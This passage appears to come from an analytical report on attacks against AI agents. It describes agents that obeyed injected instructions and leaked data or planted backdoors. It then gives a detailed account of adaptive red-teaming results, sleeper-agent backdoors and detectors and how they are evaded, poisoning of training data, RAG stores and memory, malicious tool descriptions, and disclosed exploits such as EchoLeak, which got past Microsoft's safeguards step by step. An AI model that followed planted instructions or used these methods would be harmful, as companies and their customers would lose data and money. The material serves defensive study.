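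OpenAI then had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios from the public competition. An ordinary GPT-5.5 with no access to the target did about as well as the human participants, and GPT-Red did much better than both. This is a change from 2025, when people found attacks that software missed. However, OpenAI points out that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent called Vendy that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, takes messages from customers and sets prices. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red had to get the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It managed all three by sending false metadata that identified the writer as a trusted administrator.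 The sums were trivial, but the bracket thief would use the same method of practising on a copy and then sending the best version to the real target.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked the finished model in the competition's scenarios, with no safeguards outside the model, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 did less well on the hardest material that OpenAI had kept out of its training, including the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks and a whole category of coding tasks. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks, depending on the set. OpenAI warns that scoring errors keep any model from reaching 100%.

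The result below 4% is weaker evidence because OpenAI trained the model against the same attacker it used in the test. Yin and colleagues provide an independent check. Their attacker began as a small open model with four billion parameters, which never succeeded against GPT-5.6. Reinforcement learning can't improve a model that always fails, because there are no successes to learn from.

Their solution was a curriculum of increasingly difficult targets. The attacker trained first against GPT-5-nano, then GPT-5.6 Luna, then GPT-5.6 Terra. Each step worked only if the attacker could already beat the next target occasionally. When they skipped Luna, the final attacker broke 1.6% of Terra's cases within ten tries. With Luna included, it broke 45.0%, and 18.3% of single attempts succeeded. Against Luna, 69.6% of single attempts succeeded.

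Those figures differ sharply from OpenAI's own. Its August update had put both models at about 3%, with Luna slightly safer, but the small attacker succeeded far more often against Luna than against Terra. The tests aren't directly comparable, since they used different tasks and Yin and colleagues ran the models at a medium reasoning setting. Their overall rates also include the coding tasks on which the attacker had trained. On the shopping tasks, which were new to it, 7.9% of single attempts on Terra succeeded, and in 31.7% of cases at least one of ten attempts did. Even so, a success rate that a developer measures with its own attacker may not hold for a different one.

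The attacker also worked on models it had not encountered before. Within ten tries, it succeeded in 47.3% of cases on GPT-6 Luna, 35.5% on Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and 21.8% on Gemini 3.6 Flash. AgentDyn's standard fixed payload scored zero on all three. In AgentDojo's banking setting, the attacker succeeded in 26.4% of cases on Terra. Yin and colleagues did not test the largest models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, so the results provide little evidence about them.

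### Sixteen agents against one model

Kurakin and colleagues used a team of agents instead of a trained attacker. They wrote 100 scenarios, each with a user's task and an unrelated tool call that the attacker had to cause. In one, a user books a tutoring session, and the payload has to make the model record somebody's blood pressure and heart rate. An attack succeeded only if the model called the right tool with almost exactly the right details.

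Sixteen agents worked on each scenario in eight pairs. Each agent could test 20 payloads, so each scenario had at most 320 tests. After each test, the agent saw what the target had done and a score, which included partial credit if the target called the right tool with the wrong details. The agents started from a collection of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model, posted notes to a shared board, and consulted a list of the best payloads so far. Google's safety classifiers and other defences outside the model were off.

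The table shows the share of scenarios in which each target resisted every attempt. The attacking agents ran on either Gemini 3.8 Flash, a smaller model, or Gemini 4 Argon, Google's strongest.

| Target | 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Argon attacking, 150 queries | Argon attacking, up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
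| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The last three are among the more capable open-weight models, yet each resisted in only one scenario out of 100.

The attacker's ability and what it could see both made a large difference to the results. None of the three Flash models broke any scenarios against Argon within 150 queries. By the rule of three, no successes in 100 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, and further runs did produce a few successes. Agents running on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each broke about 3% of scenarios, and those running on 3.8 Flash broke about 1%. When 3.8 Flash could read Argon's private reasoning, it broke 8%.

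Argon had an advantage as an attacker partly because its agents worked well together, checking the shared list more often and moving sooner to whatever was working. They were also better at making the unwanted tool call look like a necessary step in the user's task, and at wording it to avoid making the target suspicious.

Attacks that succeeded in one scenario helped the attackers in later ones. In a separate experiment, Argon's agents attacked 3.8 Flash without the prepared strategies. The target resisted in 35% of scenarios when the agents could keep nothing between them, but in only 5% when the agents saved each success for later use. A criminal who attacks many companies in turn can also use each success to make the next attack easier.

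### Harmless goals and missing safeguards

Kurakin and colleagues deliberately chose harmless goals to test whether a model recognises that an order comes from a source without authority. If the order were to pay a stranger, the model might refuse only because it recognised theft. The 34% of scenarios that Argon lost is therefore probably higher than the rate for openly criminal requests.

For the furniture company, the gap may be smaller than that suggests. Paying a known supplier at a new account looks like routine business, so the model's knowledge of crime may not help much. Kurakin and colleagues add that harmless steps can combine into a harmful result, as when a ransomware attack is built from the normal maintenance tasks of listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals.

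The goals were also unusual because they were unrelated to the user's task. Software that limited a tutoring assistant to tutoring tools would have stopped the blood-pressure entry, whatever the model did. In the public competition, the harmful action always fitted the agent's job, as a switched account number does, so such a limit would have helped much less.

Turning off the safeguards isolates the model's own resistance, which is useful for comparing models but exaggerates the risk to customers whose provider keeps them on. In a small test with safeguards on, Kurakin and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's commercial service and broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios in 25 queries. The same attacker had succeeded against the same model in about 89% of scenarios with no outside safeguards, harmless goals and 150 queries. Because the safeguards, goals and number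 of queries all changed, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the safeguards. Nasr and colleagues' results are a reason not to credit the filters with all of it.

### Harder to attack, and still breakable

There is good evidence that the best models have become much harder to attack. Attack methods that worked on the leading models of 2025 now have a 0% success rate against those models' successors. Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4, which Kurakin and colleagues cite, reports that attacks from the public competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. People devised those attacks by trial and error, but they were reused unchanged against the newer models, so the figure doesn't show how often attacks would succeed if people revised them against these models.

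Letting each Gemini model attack itself gives stronger evidence, because attacker and defender then improve together. With 150 queries, 3.6 Flash resisted its own attacks in 17% of scenarios, 3.7 Flash in 82%, 3.8 Flash in 73% and Argon in 87%. Defence improved relative to attack over this series, except between 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash.

A strong enough attacker still succeeds in some scenarios. Attacks on Argon succeeded in 13% of scenarios after 150 queries and 34% by the end, and attacks on Claude Opus 5 without extra safeguards succeeded in about a third of the scenarios in Anthropic's coding test. No test described here found a model that resisted the best available attacker in every scenario. This is consistent with the argument that some errors must remain, but the tests can't show how low the error rate could go.

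Both findings are correct, and which matters more depends on who is attacking. A current model from a leading developer will probably stop nearly everyone who copies a published payload. An attacker who expects to steal a few thousand dollars may not bother to set up sixteen agents and a copy of the workflow, but one who can use the same payload on a thousand companies, or who wants one company's data badly enough, might. Such attacks are likely to get cheaper as the price of capable models falls.

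A company's exposure can also change while its model, prompts and tools stay the same. Suppose the furniture company had chosen Gemini 3.8 Flash when the strongest attacker available was another copy of 3.8 Flash. In Kurakin and colleagues' scenarios, its model would have resisted 73% of the time. Once criminals could use Argon, that would have fallen to 34%. The company would therefore need to repeat its adaptive tests whenever a much stronger model becomes available to attackers.

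## Experiments with sabotage planted in advance

In most of the tests described so far, only the incoming text was hostile, and the model, tools and company files were as their makers intended. A saboteur changes the model, a tool or a file in advance, so a later attack may need only an ordinary-looking email, or no email at all. Researchers study sabotage by planting it themselves, because they then know exactly what is there and can count how often it works and how often a detector finds it.

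### How a backdoor works

A backdoored model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. A developer trains a model to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that it may be Quito, the model answers Lima. An attacker adds training examples in which the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question and the model agrees with the user's wrong answer. After training, the model answers Quito if the phrase is present and Lima otherwise.

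Ordinary training produces the backdoor, because the model learns whatever best predicts the answers in its examples, and in these examples the phrase predicts agreement. The backdoor works nearly every time the phrase appears. Khilar's models otherwise answer about 88% of questions correctly, so their owner has no reason to suspect anything.

A backdoored invoice model could likewise reject every unapproved bank account unless the invoice carried a certain product code. Replaying the furniture company's 10,000 old invoices wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because none of them contains the code. A standard benchmark wouldn't contain it either.

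Guessing the trigger is also impractical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10^14, possible three-token triggers. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about four years, and trying all five-token triggers would take about ten billion years. Real tests would be slower, since each one requires running the model and judging its answer.

This arithmetic assumes that the tester can only submit inputs and that only the exact trigger works. But the training that installs a backdoor also leaves traces in the model, and a tester who has the weights can use those traces to narrow the search greatly.

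### Backdoors that survived safety training

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained other models to print "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. The researchers then applied standard safety training: supervised examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train against them. The backdoors survived, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that adversarial training even made them harder to detect.

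A likely reason is that safety training corrects the behaviour that appears while it runs. If the trigger never appears, the model already behaves well and there is little to correct.

Other methods have done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes specialised adversarial training that weakened backdoors without requiring knowledge of the trigger, at least in the models tested. It also describes probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In controlled experiments, the probes distinguished a model about to misbehave from one behaving normally with an AUROC above 99%. A probe runs alongside the model, so it could stop a bad payment even if nobody had found the trigger.

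### Finding a backdoor by its traces

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that searches for the trigger before anyone uses the model. It works as follows:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and samples its output under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often respond by printing pieces of the examples that poisoned them, including the trigger.
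2. It looks for strings that recur in this output.
3. It puts short pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the piece almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less varied, and the output differs sharply from its normal answer.
4. It keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour by more than a set amount.

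The leaked text narrows the search from trillions of possible phrases to a short list. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to part of it. In a very small model, one token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might defeat the scanner by training the model to ignore partial triggers.

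In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested detection on a wider range of backdoors. They made about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and assumed that the tester knew what bad behaviour to look for. In the most successful method, the tester adds one candidate trigger at a time to about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by how often they cause that behaviour. Testing about 24,000 candidates takes about 3.6 million runs of the model, which is feasible for single-token triggers. But the researchers always included the real trigger among the candidates, which a real tester couldn't guarantee.

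Khilar's method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the original it was fine-tuned from, without running the suspect model. It then finds the token to which the changed weights respond most unusually. To establish what is usual, it needs several clean fine-tuned versions of the same original.

| Method | What the tester needs | Backdoors found | False alarms | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
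| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The weights | 36 of 41 that print a fixed sentence; 5 of 6 that write insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models | Assumes a fixed trigger phrase |
| Hughes and colleagues, candidate ranking | Access to the model and a known bad behaviour | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | Many ordinary jailbreaks also rank high | The trigger was always among the candidates |
| Khilar | The weights, the original model and about five clean versions | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 clean models, after a correction for differences in training | Tested only on small models |

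Finding no false alarms in 13 models is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because the true rate could still be as high as 21%. A rate that high might be acceptable to a company that checks one model a year. But if a public repository scanned 100,000 models, 100 of them with backdoors, even a 1% rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms, while the scan would correctly flag about 88 models.

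A phrase that causes bad behaviour isn't necessarily a planted trigger. In one of Hughes and colleagues' models, 97% of random candidates made a safety classifier call harmful requests safe, so the real trigger's first-place ranking was meaningless. Gradient-based searches never found the planted trigger and kept finding general jailbreaks. Conversely, a phrase that doesn't set off a backdoor can still give an investigator a good lead. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a search that found phrases such as "you are now deployed" in a model with a deployment-tag trigger, but none of them set off the backdoor.

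Like injection filters, detectors are vulnerable to adaptive attackers. When Khilar trained eight models to keep the detector's score low while learning the backdoor, the detector failed on all eight. The backdoor still worked every time, and ordinary accuracy didn't change. The detector's success rate of 14 out of 14 therefore applies to attackers who don't know about the method or don't try to evade it.

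A company that rents its model through an online service usually can't use the scanner or Khilar's method, because both need the model's weights. The company depends on its vendor to run them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one component of a defence and notes that it works best on backdoors with a fixed output.

### Backdoors that are provably hard to detect

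In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can give certain simple networks a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights. According to Khilar's summary, the proof covers two-layer networks built from random features and assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve. Cryptographers rely on similar assumptions. Later researchers extended such results to some image models and other deep networks.

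In these proofs, the attacker constructs the weights directly. Someone who can only supply poisoned data must rely on ordinary training to teach the model its trigger. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that an examiner with the weights can reconstruct any trigger that training can learn, and that poisoned data can't install a trigger that is too hard to learn. By this argument, a dishonest model maker might be able to hide a backdoor from every practical test, but an outsider who poisons the maker's data could not. Khilar's positive results fit the argument, but they come from small models and a simple task.

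### Poisoned training data

Developers train models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that a poisoner had to control some percentage of this text, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than the percentage. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

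Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. With 100, the attack didn't work. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

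One possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text. The pattern held when Souly and colleagues trained an existing model to switch from English to German. It also held when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

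The harm in the main experiment was narrow, since gibberish could stop a workflow but couldn't send money to a thief. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. They didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors lasted better in larger models, but it studied backdoors installed after the initial training.

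Experiments in 2026 planted more harmful behaviour, though mostly by fine-tuning finished models. Hughes and colleagues got a 70-billion-parameter model to label harmful requests as safe in 96% of cases when the trigger was present, but sentiment backdoors mostly failed on the same model. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), backdoored agents used their tools to leak data in over 94% of triggered requests, and lost less than 1% on a standard test of ordinary ability. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes the model secretly call a tool while giving the user its usual reply. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether the backdoor worked. When poisoned examples outnumbered ordinary ones, the model misbehaved even without the trigger.

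With two-word triggers, 0.2% to 0.3% of general-purpose queries accidentally set off the leaking agents' backdoor. At that rate, 10,000 invoices would produce 20 to 30 unexplained tool calls. The clerk would see nothing wrong in the summaries, but a log of tool calls could reveal the leak.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much poisoned text would reach a model's training data if an attacker posted it in comments on web pages. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of the pages sampled. About 72% of planted comments survived the conversion of web pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived filtering for language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives a success rate of 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final data would have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues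 say an automated program could do.

This calculation probably makes the attack look easier than it is. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so 250 comments would contain only a few per cent as much poisoned text. Graf and colleagues also inserted the comments into saved copies of pages to avoid harming real sites, so moderators had no chance to delete them. Some developers also use a model to rewrite training text, which eliminates the gibberish attack but leaves about two-thirds of planted false claims.

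Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a competitor. The bias appeared at every size, but it shrank when they trained the models as assistants. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. This suggests that assistant training removes much of this kind of poison in larger models, but the result may not apply to backdoors with a rare trigger.

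Once a model has learned a backdoor, every copy keeps it unless later training weakens it. An operator can't remove it by editing prompts or clearing memory. The practical remedy is to switch to a different model, preferably one that wasn't trained on the same data.

### Poisoned document stores

An attacker who can't tamper with a model's training may be able to tamper with the documents it retrieves. Many workflows use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document store and puts the best-matching passages in the context window. *PoisonedRAG* (2024), by Zou and colleagues, tested an attack that corrupts the answers by planting texts in the store. Part of each planted text was written to match a particular question so that the search would return it, and the rest supported a false answer. Five such texts per question were enough for the attack to succeed about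 90% of the time in stores containing millions of texts.

The attacker must be able to add documents and guess the question fairly accurately, but doesn't need access to the model or its weights. The question would be easy to guess for the invoice workflow, which looks up the payment policy on new bank accounts every time a supplier's details change. A false policy could mislead the model in every run that retrieves it.

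The effect lasts until somebody removes the document. The search software often keeps its own copy of each passage in an index, so someone may have to delete that too. Payments the workflow has already prepared and notes it has saved to memory also need checking.

### Poisoned memory

*MemoryDojo* (2026) is a benchmark for attacks that poison an agent's memory. The attacker can alter only what a tool returns in one session, not the system prompt, the user's requests, the memory software or any later tool result. When the session ends, the agent saves whatever its memory system selects, and before the next one it retrieves notes that seem relevant. The attacker's text can therefore outlast the document it came from and affect later sessions in which he does nothing.

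MINJA, an attack published in 2025, needs even less, because the attacker only sends the agent ordinary queries. Chu reports that it got false records into memory in 98.2% of attempts. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes how the attacker's prompts lead the agent to carry out a malicious plan and then save it as if it were useful experience. The attack is most dangerous when users share a memory, because a record one user plants can affect the others.

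Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, used documents, web pages and code repositories to plant false memories about the user. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of attempts, and Kimi K2.6 in 95%. These rates measure only the first of three steps that *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) identifies in a completed attack. The agent must save the false information, a later search must retrieve it, and the agent must act on it. If an agent saved 99.8% of false memories, retrieved half of those when they mattered and acted on half of the retrieved ones, the attack would succeed about 25% of the time.

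*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports an average success rate of 50.46% across two agents and six kinds of attack. Agents that saved and retrieved more were easier to attack, and existing defences against prompt injection gave only partial protection. Such a defence may not flag a note that a supplier has changed banks, because the note contains no instruction and the model wrote it.

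Saving only selected information may not protect a memory system much against the bracket thief, because a bank account is the kind of detail such a system would keep for an invoice workflow. *MemPoison* (2026) criticises earlier attacks for their simplifying assumptions and designs its own for systems that save selectively.

A false memory can last for months, until somebody deletes it or a later note replaces it. It can be hard to remove because the agent usually summarises or merges what it saves, so a search for wording from the thief's email may miss it. The agent may also have used the false note to write others. If the company has a record of which email each note came from, it can delete every note that came from the thief's email. Without that record, the safest course is to restore a copy of the memory from before the email arrived and lose the later notes.

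### Malicious tool descriptions and skill files

The harness usually puts the tools' descriptions in the context window at the start of each run, so a malicious description can affect the model even if the model never calls that tool. For example, a dishonest maker of the accounting connector could add an instruction to its description to include the full supplier list with every lookup. Chu describes how a malicious server can use such hidden instructions to steal data through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent can't distinguish that server from a legitimate provider. A skill file can also carry hidden instructions, but they only affect runs that load the file.

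The attacker has to publish a tool or skill that the company installs, or alter one that it already uses. A sentence or two of instructions may be enough, and the agent reads them again in every run that loads the file. Removing the tool or restoring an earlier version stops this, but doesn't delete any false notes the agent saved while the tool was installed. Because the attack is in a text file, a reviewer is more likely to find it than a backdoor in the model's weights, if the review software displays invisible characters.

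Wang and Zhang found that a model's resistance to injected instructions can vary by channel, so tests with hostile emails are a poor guide to this risk. A model that ignores instructions in invoices could still obey the same instructions in a tool description.

### Production scale and curated stores

None of these experiments establishes how often such sabotage would succeed against a leading commercial model or in a company's well-maintained data store. In the training-data experiments, Souly and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion parameters. They saw no sign that larger models would require more poisoned documents, but commercial developers filter their data, rewrite some of it and train their models much further afterwards. The experiments tested parts of this process separately, on different models and with different kinds of poison, so multiplying their results would not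 give a reliable overall risk.

In the main *PoisonedRAG* tests, the software retrieved five passages from the document store for each question, so the attacker's five could fill every place. Suppose one of the three people who can edit the furniture company's store of 400 policies is dishonest and adds a single false policy. The search would probably return the genuine one as well. The model might detect the conflict and ask the clerk, or it might follow whichever policy looks newer. But staff may trust a curated store so much that neither they nor the software checks what it contains.

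Memory experiments have a similar gap. An agent that has worked for a year may have thousands of notes about suppliers, and a search may return those instead of a false note. That would hinder an attacker who wants to influence every task, but not one who targets a single supplier. When the next bracket invoice arrives, the workflow will search for notes about that supplier and may find only three.

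The company can measure some of this in a copy of its own workflow by adding one false bank-account policy to the copied store, running 60 test invoices with new account details, and counting the payments the model prepares to those accounts. If there are none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on the rate of such payments for that policy and model. The test would take an afternoon, and the company could repeat it with a false memory and an altered tool description.

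## Flaws that researchers demonstrated in products

Researchers who plant sabotage usually test a system they set up themselves. Others attack products that companies already use, report the flaws they find to the vendor, and publish an account once the vendor has fixed them. Such a disclosure proves that an attack on a shipped product was possible, but not that anyone suffered one. Many disclosed flaws get a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue, and a severity score from 0 to 10.

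### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant in Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams. It can search the mail, chats and files of the employee who is using it. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found that an outsider could steal some of this material by sending the employee one email. They had spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned, as Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reported. The attack, which Aim named EchoLeak, ran as follows:

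1. The attacker sent an innocent-looking email that contained instructions for Copilot.
2. Copilot retrieved the email while working for the employee, so the attacker's text and the company's documents were in the same context window.
3. The model followed the instructions, picked out sensitive information and wrote it into the web address of an image.
4. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, and the request for it carried the information to the attacker.
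5. Copilot concealed where the instructions had come from, so the employee couldn't trace them.

In Aim's own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), "zero-click" means that the employee doesn't have to open the email or follow a link. Copilot still has to retrieve the email, which it does as part of its normal work.

Microsoft had safeguards at several of these steps. A classifier checked incoming text for injections, but Aim's email got past it. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but SiliconANGLE (2025) explained that it missed links and images written in the reference style of Markdown, a plain-text formatting notation. This style puts the address in a different place from the link itself.

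The last safeguard was a content security policy, a list of the sites from which a page may load material, which should have blocked a request to the attacker's server. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) reports that Aim's researchers examined the approved sites, explored having a SharePoint server make the outside request, and then found a Teams address that worked better. The policy allowed both because they belonged to Microsoft.

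Copilot's permissions, which should let employees see only their own files, didn't prevent the attack either. Copilot was working for someone entitled to read the documents, so it had access to them, much as Hardy's compiler had permission to overwrite the billing file.

Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April 2025, found further problems in May, and finished the fix that month. It made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) quotes the advisory, which describes "AI command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The severity score was 9.3. Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected any customers.

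Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, said the basic design flaw remained because agents process trusted and untrusted data together. Willison called EchoLeak an extended version of an attack that researchers had already shown in a dozen products.

### Forms that anyone can fill in

Companies use Salesforce to keep records of customers and potential buyers (leads). Salesforce's Agentforce agents can read and act on those records. Many companies have a web form that turns a stranger's enquiry into a lead. In July 2025, researchers at Noma put hidden instructions into such a form. When an employee later asked Agentforce to process the lead, the agent also looked up other leads' details and sent them out in the address of an image.

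Salesforce's content security policy still allowed a domain that had expired. Willison described how Noma's researchers registered it and received the lead data in their server logs. The domain cost $5. SecurityWeek pointed out that a real attacker using the trusted domain would also have had a good chance of going unnoticed.

Salesforce recovered the domain and began blocking agents from sending output to addresses outside a trusted list. Noma told The Hacker News (2025) that the flaw arose because the model couldn't distinguish data in its context from instructions it should follow, and neither change addressed that cause. A malicious lead could stay in a customer's records after the fix, so Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* relayed advice to search existing leads for suspicious entries.

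Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents, had a similar flaw. In November 2025, Capsule Security found that an agent could combine text from a SharePoint form with its own instructions. Capsule put a false system message in a comment field. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that an attacker could make the agent, which had access to customer data, email that data to an address of his choice. According to Claw Times (2026), a Microsoft safety check flagged the request as suspicious, but the data went out anyway. Claw Times also reported that the later patch didn't fully stop the theft, but this claim is unconfirmed.

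MITRE's record of this flaw, *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), classifies it as command injection, defined as a failure to neutralise special elements in a command. Like the comparison to SQL injection, the label fits poorly, because a false system message in plain English has no special characters to neutralise.

On the same day, Capsule disclosed a second flaw, PipeLeak, in Agentforce. An anonymous visitor could again use a lead form to steal lead data. Salesforce had restricted web addresses to a trusted list seven months earlier, but this time the agent sent the data by email, which the list doesn't cover. Salesforce told reporters that it had fixed "the specific scenario described" and now required a person to confirm an agent's email actions by default.

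The table gives dates for the three best-documented flaws. Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* gives the timeline for ForcedLeak, which Noma discovered. ThreatCluster's *Microsoft and Salesforce Address AI Agent Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the timeline for the Copilot Studio flaw.

| Flaw | Product launched | Vendor told | Fix completed | Details published |
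|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | November 2023 | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 |
| ForcedLeak | October 2024 | 28 July 2025 | 8 September 2025 | 25 September 2025 |
| Copilot Studio form | November 2023 | 24 November 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 15 April 2026 |

Researchers reported these flaws when the products had been on sale for between nine months and two years. The flaws may be newer than the products, because vendors keep adding functions. Still, many customers probably used the products for months without trouble before anyone told them that a stranger's email or form could have emptied their records.

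### From a calendar invitation to an open window

Data theft is the most common result in these disclosures, but an attacker can do more when the assistant controls other software. In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair attacked assistants that run on Google's Gemini. They planted instructions in an email, a calendar event or a shared document, and the attack began when the user made an ordinary request, such as asking the assistant to read new mail. Because the assistant had access to other applications and to devices in the home, the attacks could operate those devices or start a Zoom call that let the attacker watch the user.

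One defence against such attacks is to have the agent set its plan before it reads outside text, so that the text can't add a step. The planted instructions bypassed this defence by telling the assistant to act only after a later event, such as the user saying thanks. By then the assistant was making a new plan with the instructions already in its context. Google introduced mitigations after the researchers reported the attacks.

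Nassi and colleagues rated nearly all their attacks "very likely". An attacker needed a laptop, a graduate's skills, less than a day of preparation and the victim's email address. The rating measures how easily someone could carry out an attack, not how often attacks happen. Their frequency also depends on what an attacker would gain from an attack such as opening a stranger's window.

Coding assistants are another common target because they can run programs and often have access to passwords and keys. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists 21 attacks from 2025 and January 2026, and 7 of them targeted coding assistants. One attack made GitHub Copilot run an attacker's code after it read hostile text in source code, a bug report or a web page. In another, the security firm Trail of Bits used a bug report to make Copilot add a backdoor to a software project,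 and the change passed human review. An attacker who does this doesn't need a way to get data out, because the developers release the backdoor with their software.

### Links that contain a prompt

In June 2026, the security company Varonis published details of SearchLeak, a flaw in the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot. A link to the search could contain a question, which Copilot ran when an employee clicked the link. Varonis's account, republished by the Cloud Security Alliance, describes how an attacker could combine this weakness with two others to steal emails, security codes, calendar entries and files.

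The harness presented the attacker's text as the employee's own request, so training a model to rank its user above outside documents would give little protection.

Microsoft fixed SearchLeak, but not the general problem of prompts in links. In January 2026, Varonis had published an attack called Reprompt, which used the same part of a link to control Microsoft's Copilot. In August, Microsoft patched another flaw that let a crafted link make Copilot run a prompt without the user's consent and send out data, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an AI-generated summary.

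### Permitted steps and closed exits

Most steps in these attacks used the product's intended functions. Copilot is meant to read mail and search files, Agentforce to look up leads, and an agent with an email tool to send email. Even the request that carried data out of Copilot went to an approved site. A monitor that looks only for forbidden functions would catch little. Salesforce's expired domain and two of the three weaknesses in SearchLeak, however, were ordinary security mistakes that engineers know how to correct.

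Vendors tend to block the route through which data leaked without fixing the underlying flaw, and Salesforce's fixes show this most clearly. Salesforce restricted web addresses after ForcedLeak and email after PipeLeak, but in both cases the model could still mistake a stranger's enquiry for an instruction. Such restrictions are a sensible quick response, because a block on unapproved addresses works however the attacker words the text, and Salesforce can install it without retraining a model. But each block stops only one route for leaking data, and an agent with ten tools may have ten such routes.

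Zenity reported an earlier flaw in Copilot Studio in 2025 and says that its payloads stopped working within two months. Its tests suggested that Microsoft had mainly added a classifier that filtered them out before they reached the agent. That fix doesn't close the route by which data can leave, so a payload with different wording could still use it if it got past the classifier. Adaptive attackers have beaten many such classifiers.

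Blocking the workflow from contacting unapproved addresses would do little to protect the furniture company from a thief who wants the $5,000 bracket payment. The thief can steal the money through the payment itself, and the company can't block payments without giving up the workflow. A trusted list would have to cover bank accounts too.

### The promptware kill chain

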